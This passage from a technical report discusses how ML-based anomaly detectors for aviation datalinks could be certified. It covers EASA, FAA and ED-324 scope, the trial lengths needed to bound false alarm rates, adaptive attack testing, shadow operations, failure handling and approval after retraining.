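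Once published, the standard will still leave large gaps for datalink detectors. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents the scope of a late draft. The draft covers aircraft and ground systems up to DAL C or the ground equivalent, but excludes information security and admits only supervised models that stay fixed in service. Most ADS-B detectors are autoencoders that learn from unlabelled flights, so they appear to fall outside this scope. A forecasting detector may fit the scope better, since it is trained with the next message as the correct answer. The working group is preparing a separate report on information security, also with a target of 31 December.

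The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general standards. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the seven principles in the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* apply to ground systems as well as aircraft. None of the seven covers information security or adversarial inputs. The FAA also runs the country's air traffic control, so a detector it operated itself might come under a policy on internal uses of AI that the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued in August.

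The documents agree more closely on retraining than on security tools:

| Document | Changes to the model | A security tool on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Training takes place offline; a change of platform or development tools needs an impact analysis | Covers air traffic systems; until they have their own security guidance, applicants can borrow the principles for aircraft |
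| NPA 2025-07 | No learning in operation; updates go through a controlled and documented change | Intended, once a second proposal adapts the rules |
| AI Act | High-risk systems that keep learning must limit feedback loops, in which outputs shape later inputs | Depends on the aviation rules and on whether the tool counts as a safety component |
| ED-324/ARP6983 draft | Fixed models only | Covers ground systems but not their information security |
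| FAA roadmap | First approvals go to models that stay fixed in service | Covers ground systems in general |

A detector that retrained itself overnight on accepted traffic would therefore have no early route to approval on either side of the Atlantic. The restriction is sensible because such a detector would also be the easiest to poison gradually. A European provider that installs a ground detector also has to consider the existing rules for air traffic equipment. EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) describes a framework in which some equipment needs a certificate and some a declaration of conformity. A detector that sits between the controller and the radio station would probably count as part of the communication system, while one that reads a copy of the traffic might not.

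### Attacks that the developers did not choose

None of these documents sets a pass mark for a datalink detector, so the supplier and the authority have to agree on the tests. The published experiments are a good guide to what those tests should include.

The test should include whole families of attacks that were absent from training, not just new examples of familiar ones, and someone other than the developers should create these attacks. SODA's first network, for example, missed most replayed raw signals after being trained only on replayed message content.

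The number of test attacks also matters. If a detector catches all of 299 independent test attacks, the result supports a recall of at least 99% with 95% confidence, because a detector with a recall of exactly 99% would catch them all only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). But the calculation applies only to attacks drawn at random from the population that the testers used, so it does not guarantee that the detector would catch an attack chosen by a competent opponent.

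The approving authority needs results from testers who adapt their attacks to the detector. These testers should have the model's weights, know every defence, and calculate new attacks against the final version. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Alatawi tested a defence against such an attacker. The testers' messages should pass through a real encoder and describe a flight that an aircraft could make. Their report should state how far they moved the aircraft's displayed position before an alarm went off, or which false clearance they got past the detector.

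EASA's objectives allow this kind of evidence, since they call for a combination of analysis, security-oriented robustness testing and reviews. They don't specify how skilled the testers must be or how long they should test, so two applicants could satisfy the objectives with very different amounts of effort.

### How many hours without an attack

False alarms are easier to measure, because ordinary traffic is plentiful. Suppose they occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

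P(0) = e^(−λT)

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the provider needs a trial so long that a detector with that rate would have only a 5% chance of staying silent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Three false alarms in the trial raise the 3 in this formula to about 7.75. The table gives the trial length for one detector that runs continuously:

| Rate to rule out | Trial with no false alarms | Trial with three false alarms |
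|---|---|---|
| 1 per day | 3 days | 8 days |
| 1 per 100 hours | 300 hours (12.5 days) | 775 hours (32 days) |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours (4 months) | 7,750 hours (11 months) |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours (3.4 years) | 77,500 hours (8.8 years) |

Several centres that run the same model can share the work. Ten similar centres would collect 30,000 hours in about four months.

Current track detectors are far from meeting these rates. The best detector from Ngamboé and colleagues would raise about 39,000 false alarms in 3,000 hours of monitoring 100 aircraft.

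The formula gives a minimum trial length, but a trial that meets it may still prove very little. Three days in May without a false alarm would support a bound of one a day, but those days might include no thunderstorms, military exercises or navigation interference. False alarms also arrive in clusters, which breaks the formula's assumption of independence. For example, a faulty receiver could cause 50 in an hour and then none for a month. A trial should therefore last for months, even when the formula requires only days, and should cover the busiest season and the worst weather.

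Someone also has to establish that the trial hours were free of attacks, using the same comparisons with the centre's log and radar that help to clean training data. A real attack that the detector missed would not change the count of false alarms.

### Trials with the detector advising only

The safest way to collect these hours is to run the detector on a copy of live traffic while controllers work as before. EASA may give such trials some formal recognition. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the proposed Issue 03, says the proposal provides for "shadow operations" that gather data on a system before it has any authority.

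During the trial, testers can insert forged messages into the copy, which never reaches an aircraft. This lets them measure recall under live conditions, with real delays, gaps and receiver faults.

A later stage should show the alarms to staff and record how they respond. EASA's 2026 paper warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. If staff dismiss nine out of ten alarms within seconds, the detector's recall is much lower in practice than in the laboratory.

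### What happens when the detector fails

When a detector in the message path crashes, messages must either stop or pass through unchecked. Stopping them turns a software fault into a datalink outage, but letting them through gives an attacker a reason to crash the detector first. For clearances, letting messages through seems better, provided that staff learn at once that the detector is off. Simple checks, such as the comparison with the centre's log, can continue on separate hardware.

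A detector may also fail less visibly than by crashing if it receives data from outside its operating domain, for instance after a receiver fails or when a new type of drone appears. It should then report that it can't classify the data, because "normal" would be misleading. Fixed rules like those in SINAPSE's safety filter could check for such data. The supplier should test these cases by cutting off, delaying and corrupting each data feed.

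### Approval after retraining

A trial result applies only to the weights and alarm threshold that were tested. If a provider retrained its detector every month and each version needed a four-month trial, each version would be replaced before its trial ended, and none would enter service.

The provider could avoid this by keeping the recordings from the first trial. A new version could process four months of stored traffic in a few days, and the provider could compare its alarms one by one with the old version's. The new version would then need only a short live trial, followed by installation at one centre before the others. The recordings must stay out of the training data. They also become less useful with repeated use, because developers who adjust each version until it does well on the same four months are in effect training on them. The provider should therefore add new, independently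 checked recordings at intervals.

The attack tests, including the adaptive ones, also need repeating, because a change that reduces false alarms may make the detector miss attacks it used to catch. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that under EASA's approach an earlier certification does not automatically carry over when the hardware or software around the model changes. The provider and the authority could agree beforehand which updates need a full new assessment. Retraining with more recordings from the same region might need only the stored tests, but adding oceanic traffic would change the operating domain and require the full assessment.

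### Whether to approve advisory tools now

The FAA's roadmap recommends starting early with narrow, low-criticality uses and expanding as confidence grows. The agency has already agreed a method of compliance for one neural network, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, as described by Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins. The function is classed as DAL D, one level below C, because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. EASA prefers to write its guidance first, but it also supports "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025).

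Another reason to start work on approval for datalink tools is that nobody can measure a realistic false alarm rate without live traffic, and navigation providers have little incentive to supply it for a tool that no authority will consider. For much the same reason, SINAPSE's partners asked for pilot projects and further work on certification.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, insists in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that humans remain the sole decision-makers and that AI meet the same standards as any other aviation system. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach their outputs. The association accepts AI that supports analysis, so its objection to AI making decisions applies mainly to blocking, but its objection to black boxes would also cover an advisory neural network. About two-thirds of the aviation professionals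 who responded to an EASA survey expressed reservations about AI, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals*.

The cautious side could also argue that the Collins function is a poor precedent for a detector. A pilot can judge a suggested altitude, and a bad one mostly wastes fuel. Staff can likewise check an alarm, but nothing prompts them to check a message that the detector passed. EASA's 2026 paper draws a similar distinction for AI tools that approved organisations use. A tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs, but it does if they rely on an output without such a check. An advisory detector is therefore low-risk only while nobody takes the absence of an alarm to mean that a message is safe.

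Early approval therefore seems reasonable for a ground detector that reads a one-way copy of the traffic, on the condition that the provider keeps every check it had before. This condition needs enforcement because, after a year without a confirmed attack, a manager may want to stop comparing clearances with the log, believing that the detector now does this. The provider would then be relying on the detector for a task that nobody had approved it to perform.

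Blocking should wait for the results of those trials, and regulatory approval may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 systems before 2035. mefby reports that the proposed Issue 03 includes a possible reduction of one assurance level for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. This could help suppliers, but a detector's supplier would struggle to claim the reduction because the safety benefit depends on how often attacks happen, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

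Waiting also carries a risk, because the old links remain open to forgery in the meantime. Publishing ED-324 would not settle approval for most track detectors, which are trained without labels. SAE International and EUROCAE plan a second issue that covers more techniques, but until a standard covers models trained this way, each of these detectors will need its own agreement with the authority.
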